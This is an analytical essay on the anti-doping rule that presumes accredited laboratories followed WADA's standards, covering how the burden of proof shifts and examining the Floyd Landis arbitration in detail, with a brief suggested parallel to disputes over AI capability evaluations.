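# The presumption that anti-doping laboratories followed their rules, and what it suggests for AI evaluators

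## The rule and how the burden of proof moves

Anti-doping is the system of rules and tests that sports organisations use to try to keep performance-enhancing drugs out of competition. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules, chiefly the World Anti-Doping Code, which has been in force since 2004. Governments and sports bodies set up WADA as a Swiss foundation in 1999, and each side provides half of its funding. International sports federations and national agencies, such as the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), collect samples and bring cases. The Code calls them "anti-doping organisations". Athletes accept the Code as a condition of competing. If an athlete contests a charge, arbitrators decide it, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne hears appeals.

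Many of these cases depend on a laboratory result. The presence of a prohibited substance in an athlete's urine or blood is itself the offence, whether or not the athlete meant to take it, so a sound result leaves little to argue about. Larry Bowers observed in *The International Antidoping System and Why It Works* (2009) that an athlete who wants to escape a sanction can attack only the sample collection and the laboratory's work. Bowers worked for USADA and had testified as an expert for it, which matters for some of his other claims.

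Arbitrators presume that an accredited laboratory followed WADA's rules, so at the outset nobody has to prove that it did. An athlete who disagrees must point to a particular fault. AI developers and regulators face a similar question about who has to prove that a test was done properly when an evaluator, a body that tests what an AI model can or will do, reports a dangerous ability and the developer disputes the test.

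### From the bottle to the finding

An official watches the athlete produce the urine. The athlete chooses a transport kit, pours the urine into two bottles, A and B, checks that the ratchet locks have closed, and sees both bottles go back into the container. The laboratory does not learn whose urine it has. It opens the A bottle, analyses small portions (aliquots) of the urine, and leaves the B bottle sealed. If it finds a prohibited substance or evidence of its use, it reports an adverse analytical finding, commonly called a positive test. For most substances, any amount is enough. For some, mainly those that the body also makes, the laboratory reports a finding only above a fixed value, the decision limit.

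The athlete may now send a representative to the laboratory to check the B bottle's identity and seal and to watch its analysis. When Floyd Landis, the American cyclist who finished first in the 2006 Tour de France, contested his test, two lawyers and a technical expert attended for him, and two scientists attended for the anti-doping side. Under WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code* (2009), a B sample that confirms the A sample proves the offence. The A sample alone is enough if the athlete waives the B analysis and nobody carries it out.

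WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (ISL), a mandatory rulebook that dates from November 2002, governs everything the laboratory does along this path. WADA approved the latest edition in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 together with a new edition of the Code. Its 161 pages cover the reception of samples, the taking of aliquots, analysis, quality control, reporting and storage. WADA also issues technical documents with more detailed instructions on particular points, such as the criteria for identifying a substance. Once WADA has approved and published a technical document, it is part of the ISL and overrides older text on the same topic, so a laboratory that ignores one has departed from the ISL.

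The timing rules for these documents favour the athlete. If WADA lowers a decision limit, the laboratory may not apply the lower figure to samples collected before the new document's effective date. If WADA raises a limit or tightens the criteria for identification, the laboratory must apply the change as soon as WADA publishes it.

A laboratory earns the presumption through accreditation. A national accreditation body inspects it against ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for testing laboratories, and against the ISL. Bowers notes that WADA is not, strictly, an accrediting body. The laboratory also needs the backing of a national anti-doping organisation and must succeed in WADA's proficiency programme, in which WADA sends out samples, most of them urine from people who have taken a prohibited substance. Some samples are blind (the laboratory knows it is being tested but not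 what the sample contains) and some are double-blind (the sample looks like routine work). Under the 2027 ISL, a laboratory passes through applicant, candidate and probationary stages before full accreditation, and WADA can later restrict its testing, suspend it or revoke its status.

All this is good evidence that a laboratory can do the work, but weaker evidence of how its staff handled a particular sample. The laboratory's record of that sample's analysis is called the documentation package. An athlete who contests the finding receives this package, and most challenges begin with it.

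### Who proves what

The anti-doping organisation carries the overall burden of proof. Under Article 3.1 of WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, it must establish the offence to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel, bearing in mind how serious the allegation is. That standard is higher than a balance of probability (more likely than not) but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. WADA compares it to the standard most countries use for professional misconduct. Bowers defends it against calls for proof beyond reasonable doubt, arguing that anti-doping bodies cannot compel testimony and have very limited powers to obtain documents.

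Under Article 3.2.2, the panel starts by presuming that a WADA-accredited or WADA-approved laboratory analysed the sample and kept custody of it in accordance with the ISL. The organisation therefore does not have to call the technicians or prove each entry in the log.

The athlete can rebut the presumption by establishing a departure from the ISL "which could reasonably have caused" the finding. WADA's comment to the article sets different standards of proof for the departure and for its link to the finding. The athlete must show on a balance of probability that the departure happened, but need only show that it could have caused the finding to what the comment calls a "somewhat lower" standard, which is the plain meaning of the words "could reasonably have caused".

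If the athlete manages both, the burden shifts to the organisation, which must prove, again to the panel's comfortable satisfaction, that the departure did not cause the finding. If it cannot, the finding no longer supports the charge.

WADA requires organisations to adopt these provisions in substance, so that the same rule applies to athletes everywhere. In New Zealand, for example, the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the 2027 wording, with "the Commission" in place of the anti-doping organisation.

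| What is at issue | Who must prove it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| An anti-doping rule violation occurred | Anti-doping organisation | Comfortable satisfaction |
| The laboratory followed the ISL | Nobody, unless the athlete rebuts the presumption | None |
| The laboratory departed from the ISL | Athlete | Balance of probability |
| The departure could reasonably have caused the finding | Athlete | Somewhat below balance of probability |
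| The departure did not cause the finding | Anti-doping organisation, once the burden has shifted | Comfortable satisfaction |

The substance, rule and figures in this example are invented. The substance has a decision limit of 100 nanograms per millilitre, and the laboratory reports 130. A technical document requires laboratories to run a control sample of known strength before and after each batch. The athlete's expert finds a record of the first control in the documentation package but none of the second. The laboratory's director thinks that somebody ran the second control and lost the printout. The panel considers it 70% likely that nobody ran it. Because that is more likely than not, the athlete has proved a departure from the rule.

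The missing control could have caused the finding only if the instrument read at least 30% too high, because only then would the true concentration be at or below 100. According to the laboratory's maintenance history, the instrument drifted that far in 2 of the last 40 batches, or 5%. The Code attaches no percentage to "could reasonably have caused". If the panel decides that a fault this instrument has shown twice is a reasonable possibility, the burden shifts to the organisation. The organisation answers with the B sample, which measured 126 when the laboratory ran it on another instrument with both controls in place. The panel is satisfied that drift did not produce the positive, and the finding stands.

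If the organisation has no such B result and relies on the maintenance history alone, the same 5% chance that shifted the burden leaves a 95% chance that drift did not cause the adverse finding. A panel might well find that comfortable enough. An athlete can therefore shift the burden and still lose the case without the organisation producing any new evidence. This is possible because some fairly small probabilities are high enough to satisfy "could reasonably have caused" but low enough to allow "comfortable satisfaction".

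The burden of proof matters most when neither side can establish whether a fault affected the result. Without the instrument's maintenance history, the athlete can show only that instruments of this type sometimes drift by 30%, and the organisation cannot show that this one did not. On that evidence, the organisation loses if the burden has shifted to it, and otherwise the athlete loses. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how readily a panel accepts that a fault could have mattered. The Code's test is whether the fault could "reasonably" have caused the finding, and it sets no numerical threshold.

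Two neighbouring provisions limit what an athlete can challenge. Article 3.2.1 creates a separate presumption that methods and decision limits are scientifically valid if WADA has approved them after scientific consultation. Article 3.2.3 covers mistakes outside the laboratory, such as those in collecting the sample. Since the 2027 edition, a comment on that article has ruled out voiding a finding for a "fundamental" breach unless the breach could reasonably have caused the finding.

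### When the causal link entered the text

The athlete's task was once easier. In WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code* (2003), where the rule was Article 3.2.1, the athlete rebutted the presumption by establishing "that a departure from the International Standard occurred". Any departure, however remote from the result, shifted the burden to the organisation, which then had to prove that the departure "did not change the test result", as the comment put it.

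If the invented laboratory's only mistake were a wrong date on one page of the record, it would have breached the ISL, but the wrong date could not have raised a concentration from below 100 to 130. Under the 2003 wording, the burden would still have moved to the organisation, which would have had to show that the mistake did not cause the positive. That would take a few minutes for one wrong date, but could take days of hearing for thirty such slips, some of them in technical matters on which experts can disagree. Under the present wording, the burden does not move unless the athlete can connect the wrong date to a mix-up of samples or some other error that could have produced the positive.

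The texts show fairly closely when the wording changed. WADA's board opened the first review of the Code in February 2006. Consultation began that April and went through three rounds, each with its own draft, according to *A Greater Resolve, a Stronger Code* (2008), an issue of WADA's magazine *Play True*. Version 3.0, published as WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code* (2007), already contains the words "could reasonably have caused". The board approved the revised Code on 17 November 2007, and the 2009 edition, the first to apply the new test, took effect on 1 January 2009. For the five years before that, which include all of the Landis case, the Code itself used the 2003 wording.

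WADA's reason for the change is much harder to establish. Neither version 3.0 nor the 2009 Code gives one, and the comments to the article only restate the rule. Play True presented the revision under the themes of firmness and fairness, and its leading examples were longer bans for aggravated doping and shorter ones where an athlete had not meant to enhance performance. *World anti-doping code revised* (Weislo, 2007), a Cyclingnews report on the first draft, did not mention the laboratory rule. WADA's director general, David Howman, described the revisions to Weislo as "tweaks" and denied that any doping scandal had influenced them.

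These documents don't settle whether WADA changed the wording in response to Landis, whose lawyers were attacking a French laboratory while the drafts circulated. The dates only weakly suggest that it did, because the review began months before Landis gave his sample. The drafters also put the same causal words into the adjoining provision, on departures from WADA's other standards, which looks more like a general policy on procedural error than a fix to one rule after one case. But Howman's denial covered the revision as a whole, and he had an interest in making it.

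Bowers, writing a few months after the 2009 Code took effect, comes closest to stating a rationale. He explained that requiring the athlete to show that a laboratory mistake caused the finding avoids unrelated testimony that wastes time and resources. That purpose is plausible, but he misstates the rule in a way that hurts athletes, who need to show only that the mistake *could reasonably have* caused the finding. In the invented example, a 5% chance of drift may be enough under the actual rule, while Bowers's version would require a chance above 50%, which the athlete would never have reached. Bowers was also an employee of the organisation that prosecuted Landis, and his article is not a record of what the drafters intended.

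A later comment makes his reading even harder to defend. The 2009 comment required the athlete to establish, by a balance of probability, a departure that could reasonably have caused the finding. It did not include the sentence that sets a "somewhat lower" standard of proof for causation, which appears in the comment to the 2021 edition. By then, WADA had renumbered the rule as Article 3.2.2. The 2027 edition leaves the article and its comment unchanged.

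### The dispute over the presumption

One practical reason for the presumption is money. Without it, an organisation would have to prove in every contested case that the laboratory had calibrated its instruments, trained its staff, stored the bottles at the right temperature and recorded each transfer. The 2003 Code quotes a CAS panel that feared "costly litigation that may well cripple federations", particularly those with modest budgets. That panel was defending a different rule, which makes an athlete liable without proof of intent, but the same federations would also have to pay to prove routine laboratory work in each contested case if there were no presumption.

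WADA's own reason for the presumption is uniformity. Its introduction to the 2003 Code says that applying the same burdens of proof across all signatories is critical to harmonisation, whether a federation, a national body or CAS hears the case. This is a reasonable argument for having a single rule, but it doesn't favour this one, because a rule that made every organisation prove compliance from the start would be just as uniform.

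A better argument for the presumption is that accreditation inspectors are better placed than arbitrators to check a laboratory. The inspectors have technical expertise and visit the premises, and the proficiency programme tests the laboratory on samples whose contents WADA knows. CAS arbitrators need only legal training. If each panel had to examine the laboratory's general competence, lawyers would be repeating the inspectors' work with less knowledge and under worse conditions. Bowers gives an example from the Landis hearings. The cyclist's experts argued that the laboratory had failed to remove the lifting rings from the magnet of one of its instruments, and that the rings could distort the magnetic field. The laboratory had not used that instrument on Landis's sample. The manufacturer had installed it, and it met its specifications with the rings in place. Bowers thought the testimony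 was meant to make the staff look incompetent. WADA would understandably want a rule that keeps such evidence out.

One large objection to all this is that the athlete has to find the fault, even though the laboratory made the record, keeps the instruments and employs the people who know what happened, and the athlete was not there for the A analysis. Bowers argues that anti-doping bodies deserve a standard of proof below reasonable doubt because they cannot compel witnesses. Athletes cannot compel witnesses either, yet under Article 3.2.2 they have to look for evidence inside a laboratory that someone else runs.

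An episode that Bowers uses to criticise the defence shows how hard that search can be. Landis published 370 pages of his documentation package on the internet and invited volunteers to look for errors; the full laboratory evidence ran to more than 4,000 pages. Arnie Baker, who wrote in Landis's support, argued from these papers that bacteria had contaminated the urine and that the laboratory should have stopped the analysis. He relied on a peak in the B sample that the laboratory's software had labelled as epitestosterone, a natural steroid that laboratories measure alongside testosterone. Bowers answered that the peak had emerged from the instrument at the wrong time to be epitestosterone. The A sample showed no excess of epitestosterone, a chemical marker of bacterial growth was missing, and the urine had arrived frozen within eight hours of collection. The charge also rested on a test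 that bacteria do not affect.

Bowers has the stronger argument on the chemistry. He concludes that people who look for errors one at a time, without studying the whole package, will find errors that are not there. But the laboratory itself printed the wrong label in its report, and it took a specialist with decades in the field not to be misled by it. An athlete without such a specialist will follow false leads like Baker's and may miss a real fault. The presumption disadvantages athletes least when they can pay for expert help, and even Landis, a Tour de France winner, was asking strangers for it.

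### What the athlete can obtain, and use

An athlete has few ways to check the laboratory's work. A representative can watch the opening and analysis of the B sample, but this reveals little about what happened to the A sample days or weeks earlier. If the laboratory runs both by the same faulty method, the B result will repeat the error and seem to confirm the A result. The documentation package covers the analysis of the athlete's own sample, so it can reveal a missing control or a gap in the chain of custody. It is unlikely to reveal a fault that shows up only in the instrument's behaviour over the preceding months or in the results of other people's samples. The athlete in the invented example needed the history of 40 earlier batches to show that a missing control could matter. An athlete who cannot get such a history may prove the departure but fail to prove causation.

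In the text that the Sport Integrity Commission has adopted, which follows the 2027 Code, Article 3 gives the laboratory the benefit of the presumption without requiring it to open its files in return. The article allows a panel to draw an adverse inference when an athlete refuses to appear and answer questions, but it has no equivalent provision for a laboratory that declines to produce a record. A panel may still weigh such a refusal, since facts can be established by any reliable means, but the article does not instruct it to.

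The 2027 ISL also limits how an athlete can use the facts they obtain. Compliance with the ISL, its technical documents and its technical letters (shorter instructions on single issues) is enough to show that the laboratory performed the procedures properly, "as opposed to another alternative standard, practice or procedure". An expert who testifies that any good university laboratory would have run a third control has therefore not identified a departure, even if the control would have been sensible. Because WADA writes the standard, it decides which mistakes can count.

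Under the same article, an athlete also cannot rely on a laboratory's failure to follow a requirement that was in force on the day of the analysis if WADA has deleted that requirement by the time of the hearing. This has some merit where WADA dropped a step because experience had shown it to be useless, but the causal test already covers those cases, since skipping a useless step could not reasonably have caused a positive. The deletion rule therefore matters mainly where the broken requirement did bear on the result and WADA removed it for some other reason. In those cases, the athlete loses an argument that was good when the laboratory made its mistake.

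## The first Landis hearing: one test rejected, the other upheld

Floyd Landis's case was heard in May 2007 under the rules of cycling's international federation, the UCI. Those rules used the 2003 wording, so any departure from the ISL would shift the burden to USADA.

USADA relied on two tests of the urine that Landis gave on 20 July 2006, after stage 17 of the Tour, and either test could prove the offence alone. The French national laboratory in Paris reported a ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone (the T/E ratio) of about 11, against WADA's limit of 4. The laboratory also ran an isotope test, which detects synthetic testosterone by its lower share of carbon-13, a slightly heavier form of carbon. This test compared testosterone's breakdown products with a reference steroid that testosterone use does not affect. A difference of 3 parts per thousand counts as positive, and Landis's largest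 difference was above 6.

Three arbitrators heard the evidence from 14 to 23 May in a courtroom at Pepperdine Law School in Malibu, California. Landis used his right under USADA's rules to make the hearing public, and anyone could watch it live online. USADA had nominated Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, and Landis had nominated Christopher Campbell, a Californian lawyer and former Olympic wrestler. They could not agree on a chairman, so the American Arbitration Association, which administered the case, appointed Patrice Brunet, a Montreal lawyer. The Los Angeles Times' *Landis bashes arbitration process* described McLaren as generally known to favour prosecutors and Campbell as known for concern about athletes' rights. Brunet's vote was therefore likely to decide the case.

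In the American Arbitration Association's *Arbitration Award* of 20 September 2007, McLaren and Brunet dismissed the T/E charge, upheld the isotope charge, took away Landis's Tour result and banned him for two years from 30 January 2007. They refused to treat a telephone conversation between Landis and the former Tour winner Greg LeMond as a confession, so the verdict rests on the laboratory's work. Campbell would have acquitted Landis, and his dissent is the American Arbitration Association's *United States Anti-Doping Agency v. Floyd Landis* (2007).

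### Access to the laboratory's records

In addition to the documentation package, Landis asked for the instruments' raw electronic files, the laboratory's full operating procedures, its maintenance logs, its figures for measurement uncertainty, and the data behind its criteria for calling an isotope test positive. USADA replied that under the ISL a laboratory need not produce anything outside the package, even for a hearing. It also argued that the panel could not order the laboratory to do more than the Code required, because the laboratory was a witness and not a party. Landis's lawyers pointed to USADA's own protocol, which excused laboratories from producing further documents "unless ordered to do so by an arbitrator".

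The laboratory offered to let Landis's expert read the data on its premises but would not let copies leave. USADA's stated reason was that others might manipulate them. USADA agreed to hand over calibration data for the instruments, and the panel ordered it to produce certain other documents. The panel also told the laboratory to supply charts from its earlier positive isotope tests, and had the raw files reprocessed under supervision. It refused to let Landis question laboratory staff under oath before the hearing. The journalist Michael Hiltzik reported in 2007 that the arbitrators thought they had no authority to compel this testimony.

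Both sides agreed that nobody had handed over electronic data files in a doping case before. Landis saw more of a laboratory's work than earlier athletes had, but this took months of argument by a well-funded legal team.

To avoid a battle of experts, the panel also appointed its own scientist. Landis had objected in advance to anyone who worked for a WADA-accredited laboratory. The two sides agreed on two outside candidates in turn, but the arbitrators searched for themselves and proposed Francesco Botrè, the head of the WADA-approved laboratory in Rome. *When science, peer review & independent experts are anything but* (2007), a blog post critical of USADA's case, is the source for his connection with Rome. Landis's lawyers interviewed Botrè and accepted him, which weakens any later complaint about the choice. But his role grew from supervising the reprocessing, as the panel had first wanted,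 to sitting through the hearing and advising the three arbitrators, all lawyers, on the chemistry. His own laboratory depended on WADA for its accreditation.

### One ion instead of three

To measure the T/E ratio, the laboratory sends an extract of the urine through a gas chromatograph, a long heated tube from which different compounds emerge at different times. A mass spectrometer then breaks each compound into charged fragments, called ions, and sorts them by mass. Checking for several ions in the right proportions makes a false match much less likely than relying on the time of emergence or a single ion, because two compounds can emerge together and unrelated compounds can break into fragments of the same mass.

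A WADA technical document required laboratories confirming a finding in this way to acquire "at least three diagnostic ions". The Paris laboratory monitored one, with a mass of 432, in its confirmation tests on both the A and B samples. Bruce Goldberger, a forensic toxicologist who testified for Landis, said that more than ten compounds produce that ion in abundance, some of them unrelated to steroids. If one of these had emerged at the same time as the testosterone, the testosterone peak, and therefore the ratio, would have looked too large.

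The panel, including Campbell, rejected two possible excuses for the laboratory. The technical document introduced its list as "examples of acceptable criteria", but the panel read the three ions as a requirement. The laboratory's general accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 covered the way it had done the test, but the panel held that this accreditation counts only where the ISL and its technical documents do not deal with a point.

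The burden of proof moved to USADA, and the panel found in one sentence that USADA had not met it. The award describes no evidence that the missing ions had not affected the result, and Landis's lawyers said that USADA had offered none. The panel added that it was not finding the ratio to be normal.

The laboratory had run the B sample three times and got nearly the same ratio as in the A sample, but it measured the same single ion each time, so an interfering compound would have inflated every result. Don Catlin, the former head of the accredited laboratory in Los Angeles, testified that the stage 17 ratio stood out from Landis's earlier tests in a way that normal physiology could not explain. An interfering compound in that one urine sample could explain it. USADA's best answer would have been data on the other ions. According to the award, the laboratory had acquired at least three at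 some point but failed to monitor them in the confirmation. If those data showed the right proportions, USADA might have saved the charge, but the award mentions no attempt to use them.

### Why the isotope finding survived

Landis made the same argument against the isotope test, that the laboratory had not properly identified what it measured. The isotope instrument burns each compound to carbon dioxide before measuring the carbon, so it cannot show what the compound was. The laboratory therefore identifies the steroids by running the extract through an ordinary mass spectrometer, then looks for the same peaks in the isotope instrument's output. If the analyst picks the wrong peak, the carbon value is for the wrong substance.

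The technical document required a compound's time of emergence to match that of a reference sample to within 1% or 0.2 minutes, whichever was smaller. Wolfram Meier-Augenstein, an isotope specialist from Queen's University Belfast, compared Landis's times on the two instruments and found differences of up to 7.2%. Thomas Brenna of Cornell University, testifying for USADA, explained that the times differed because gas in the isotope instrument passes through extra tubing, where combustion takes place, and this delays every compound by the same amount. In the majority's example, two compounds that emerge after 10 and 5 minutes on the first instrument emerge after 11 and 6 on the second, so even the ratio between the times changes, from 2 to 1.83. The laboratory had also heated the two columns on different schedules. Meier-Augenstein accepted that the times on each instrument, taken separately,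 met the 1% limit.

The majority concluded that the limit does not apply to comparisons between two kinds of instrument, so Landis had not proved a departure from the rules and USADA had nothing to rebut. Even Campbell was not sure that Meier-Augenstein was right about this.

The majority looks correct on the chemistry, but its reasoning leaves a gap. A few pages earlier, it had written that without the time limit nobody could be certain that the analyst had chosen the right peaks. After ruling that the limit does not cover this comparison, it relied on the analysts' practice of matching the overall pattern of peaks, with a marker compound as a reference point. It cited no rule on how closely the patterns must agree. An athlete can prove a departure only from a written requirement, so the presumption was hardest to rebut at a step for which WADA had written no specific requirement.

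Landis did prove one departure in the isotope test. The laboratory's own procedure called for a monthly check that the instrument gave the same carbon value for weak and strong signals (its "linearity"), but the laboratory went 35 days between checks, from 26 June to 31 July. Because the procedure was part of the laboratory's accreditation, the majority treated the lapse as a breach of the ISL, and the burden of proof shifted again.

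This time USADA had evidence that the instrument was working. It had passed a check within the 30 days before each of the two analyses. It had also correctly measured a control mixture with known carbon values, and Meier-Augenstein acknowledged that this showed the instrument was working well. The majority found this proved on the balance of probabilities. The Code now requires comfortable satisfaction at this stage, which is a higher standard, but the evidence would probably have met that too. The control mixture tested much the same thing as the late check would have, whereas USADA had no such substitute for the missing ions.

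The majority also relied on the reprocessed files, which are weaker evidence than it supposed. Under Botrè's supervision, the laboratory's analyst reprocessed the raw data in four ways, once by the original manual method and three times with different automatic settings or newer software. The finding depended mainly on one pair of steroids, a breakdown product called 5-alpha-androstanediol and the reference steroid pregnanediol. Their difference exceeded 3 every time, in both samples. But in one automatic mode, the difference also exceeded 3 in the blank urine, the laboratory's negative control, rising from about 1.6 to about 3.5. The same thing happened to the blank from the B analysis when the analyst ran the files on the newer instrument.

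A procedure that makes a clean urine sample look positive is weak confirmation of a positive result. The majority dismissed this point because it said these shifts did not concern 5-alpha-androstanediol. That was a mistake, since Botrè's report, which the majority had quoted fifteen pages earlier, names that compound.

The mistake doesn't clear Landis, because his result was so far above the limit. The blank moved by about 2 units, and an error of that size would still leave his difference, which was above 6, at more than 4. The same reasoning applies to a complaint about the marker compound, whose measured carbon value was off by as much as 1.18 units when the laboratory's tolerance was 0.5. The majority found that the marker was there to time the peaks, not to check carbon values, and that an error of 1.18 would still have left the finding positive. If Landis's difference had been 3.5,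 either problem could have decided the case.

As far as the missing ions were concerned, the two tests were independent enough for one to stand when the other failed. The T/E test compared testosterone and epitestosterone by counting one fragment. The isotope test measured the carbon in other steroids, which the laboratory had prepared and identified separately. A stray compound that inflated the testosterone peak in the first test would not alter the carbon value of 5-alpha-androstanediol in the second unless it also emerged with that steroid. The majority could also cite CAS decisions that upheld isotope results after bacteria made the T/E ratio unreliable.

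Both tests used the same urine, in the same laboratory, with the same habits of record-keeping. If somebody had swapped or contaminated the bottles, both results would be worthless. Campbell argued more broadly that there was little reason to trust a laboratory with the very difficult isotope test when it had failed at the simple T/E test. That is a good reason to examine the isotope evidence more closely, but it doesn't show that the carbon values were wrong.

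### Seven other samples

The laboratory also held B samples from seven other days of the Tour. The matching A samples had all passed the laboratory's T/E test in 2006. In December 2006, USADA told Landis it wanted to run isotope tests on the B samples. He objected that a B sample exists to confirm an A result, and that no A urine remained. A majority of the panel allowed the tests in March 2007 but ruled that they could not lead to new charges. The panel also gave Landis's experts the same right to attend as at the original B test. The laboratory analysed his samples among three others so that the technicians would not know which were his.

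Four of the seven samples, from stages 11, 15, 19 and 20, showed signs of synthetic testosterone. Their T/E ratios were 2.5, 1.8, 2.5 and 1, all well below the limit of 4. USADA took this as a pattern of doping that the T/E test had missed. The laboratory's isotope test may instead have been producing false positives, in which case the new results would count against the stage 17 finding. The three negatives show at least that the laboratory's method did not give a positive result for every sample from Landis.

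John Amory, a physician at the University of Washington who sat on USADA's own anti-doping review board, testified for Landis without pay. He thought the results were inconsistent with each other. He argued that if the stage 17 ratio really was 11, then testosterone raised Landis's ratio sharply, and it should have done so on the other four days as well. This argument is awkward for Landis because it depends on a ratio that the panel had thrown out at his request. Without that ratio, only Amory's more general claim remains, that in published studies a positive isotope result comes with a raised T/E ratio.

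He also argued, separately from the ratio, that two breakdown products, 5-alpha-androstanediol and 5-beta-androstanediol, should change together when someone takes testosterone. In the stage 17 urine, the first was far over the limit but the second was under it.

The majority did not answer any of this. Perhaps it thought it did not have to, because a biologically odd result is not a departure from the ISL. But USADA also had the overall burden of proving doping to the panel's comfortable satisfaction, and doubts about whether a result makes biological sense bear directly on that. Five of USADA's experts had testified that the stage 17 charts were a reliable basis for the finding. The majority was entitled to prefer their testimony, but it should have explained why.

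The safeguards for the new tests also failed. In *United States Anti-Doping Agency v. Floyd Landis*, a separate dissent written before the hearing, Campbell (2007) records that USADA admitted the laboratory had deliberately kept Landis's experts out of some of the testing. USADA's excuse was that one of them had led USADA's expert to believe he would not come on the Sunday. Landis asked the panel to exclude the results. USADA filed its reply at about 12:10 a.m. on 1 May, and about five hours later McLaren and Brunet rejected the request without consulting Campbell or telling him they were going to rule.

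The arbitrators were prudent to give the four positives hardly any weight in the final award, after what had happened to the observers. They wrote that the new results might corroborate the stage 17 finding, but did not include them among their reasons for upholding it.

### Whether many small errors add up

Landis's lawyers counted 39 errors in the laboratory's paperwork, including corrections without initials or dates and one wrong sample number. The technical document on custody required staff to correct a mistake with a single line, initials and a date. The majority found a departure here too, so USADA again had to prove it was harmless. USADA showed that the right number appeared every time the laboratory put Landis's urine on an instrument. The laboratory also produced its reports on two other samples whose numbers had come up in the dispute. Both samples were negative, so a mix-up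 with either could not have produced a positive.

The lawyers then argued that the laboratory's failings, taken together, made its results untrustworthy. It had no manual for the isotope instrument and no training programme for its operators. Simon Davis, a mass spectrometry engineer who had watched the analysts work, thought they did not understand the machine or its software. The majority accepted that the training seemed to lack the rigour it would expect, given what a positive test does to an athlete, and that some of the other matters gave "cause for concern". But it considered the errors one at a time, found that none had broken a rule in a way that could have affected the finding, and so gave them no weight together.

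That method can go wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that USADA shows for each of 39 errors a 99% chance that it did not cause the positive. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of them caused it is only about 68%. Visible errors also suggest there may be others that nobody has found. USADA answered most of the labelling errors together, using the correct number at every instrument and a positive B sample from a separate bottle. This protects the majority's conclusion on the paperwork, because the small doubts did not multiply. The complaints about training are harder to dismiss this way because they concern the laboratory's skill in analysing both samples.

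The majority called the corrections "sloppy practice" and warned that if it continued, a similar error might lead to the dismissal of a finding in future. It is hard to see how it could, since another missing initial would not cause a positive any more than the one in 2006 did, and the rule gave panels no power to dismiss a finding as punishment for bad habits. The warning makes sense only for records so poor that the organisation can no longer trace the sample. Even for such records, the warning became weaker in 2009, when the causal test took effect.

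The majority seems to have been uneasy about the standard itself. Landis's experts came from research and forensic laboratories, which they said followed stricter rules. The majority held that those rules were irrelevant, but it also asked whether the presumption gave anti-doping laboratories "too much leniency" and left that question for others to answer.

### Campbell's charges against the laboratory

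Campbell's dissent opens with a verse from Luke about people who are dishonest in small things, and argues that laboratories should be held to their rules as strictly as athletes are. This misreads the rule, because even the 2003 wording let the organisation prove that a breach had done no harm. His specific charges have to be judged separately, and they vary widely in strength.

In an isotope test, the laboratory runs controls and samples in a fixed sequence, and the controls can validate only the results from that sequence. Campbell's most serious accusation was that, for both the A and the B sample, the laboratory had presented results from different sequences as if they came from one, and had deleted the data that would have shown which sequences they came from. One of the analysts had testified that only the technicians would know what had happened to the deleted data.

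The majority treated the charge that somebody had discarded a failed control run as an allegation of conspiracy, and rejected it because the analysts did not know whose urine they had. That reason answers a charge of malice towards Landis, but somebody could discard a failed control without knowing whose sample it was. The majority also accepted that there were long gaps between runs, one of more than five hours, but found that the ISL did not require an unbroken sequence. The ISL did require an audit trail for changes to reported data, and the majority never decided whether this covered deleted controls. If it did, USADA had to prove the deletion harmless without the deleted data.

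Campbell's proof is also incomplete. He cited Landis's written submissions, not the laboratory's records, for the mixing of sequences. He reported that Botrè could not work out where the data had come from, but conceded that this remark was not evidence. Even so, the majority's reasons are thinner here than on any other point it addressed.

His charge about custody is weaker. Cynthia Mongongu, one of the analysts, testified that she had handed the A bottle to a colleague at 11:25 on 22 July for tests of density and acidity. The custody record showed no such tests, and showed the colleague receiving the bottle more than an hour later. The majority found that it could use the original documents to place the bottle in a controlled room throughout, and noted that the technical document said only that staff "should" record a change of possession. It held that testimony can fill gaps in the record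 but cannot undermine a record that is otherwise in order. This is odd, since a witness who contradicts a document gives good reason to doubt it. The majority's better argument was that the B sample came from a separate bottle and was also positive, so a lapse with the A bottle could not explain the finding.

Campbell also suspected fraud in a log of reference solutions. Someone had changed two dates in it from March 2007 to March 2006, and the handwriting looked the same across five months of entries. According to Campbell, USADA did not challenge the allegation, and the majority did not mention the log. He also inferred malice from the leak of the seven new results to the press within a day. The laboratory's director stated in an affidavit that, to the best of his knowledge, his staff were not the source. Even if they were, a leak after the measurements is poor evidence that the measurements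 were wrong.

Campbell had a better case against the independence of USADA's witnesses than the majority allowed. WADA's code of ethics forbids laboratory staff to act in ways "detrimental to the anti-doping program". Christiane Ayotte, the head of the accredited laboratory in Montreal, admitted that the code would keep her from testifying for an athlete even if she knew another laboratory had made a mistake. Catlin said that WADA had rebuked him for testimony that helped an athlete, although USADA had asked him to give it. The majority replied that the code prohibits perjury and that it would be dangerous to assume that laboratory directors lie under oath. It also noted Ayotte's assurance that she would report a serious error to the testing authority.

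But the code can distort the evidence even if no director lies. Catlin testified that if he had thought the finding wrong, he would have had nothing to do with the case. An athlete therefore cannot call the directors who disagree with a finding, and the panel hears only from those who support it. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that most of USADA's witnesses worked for WADA laboratories or held WADA research grants. Their unanimity about the stage 17 charts is therefore weaker evidence than the majority took it to be.

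Campbell's last charge was that another laboratory would have cleared Landis. The accredited laboratory in Los Angeles and the Australian laboratory both required two breakdown products to be positive. The Paris laboratory had first listed two differences in the B sample as positive, but one was only 3.51, below the 3.8 it had to exceed after allowing for measurement uncertainty. That left one pair, with a difference above 6. Campbell argued that the failure to allow for uncertainty had caused a false finding. That doesn't follow, because the remaining pair was far over the limit and the majority read WADA's criterion as requiring only one positive.

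The majority did not discuss the other laboratories' criteria, and the rule did not require it to, since only WADA's standard counted. But if Campbell was right about those criteria, whether Landis was found to have doped depended partly on which accredited laboratory tested his urine. WADA justifies the presumption by the need to treat athletes alike everywhere, but in 2006 its standard did not ensure equal treatment for the isotope test.

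## The Landis appeal: every challenge to the laboratory fails

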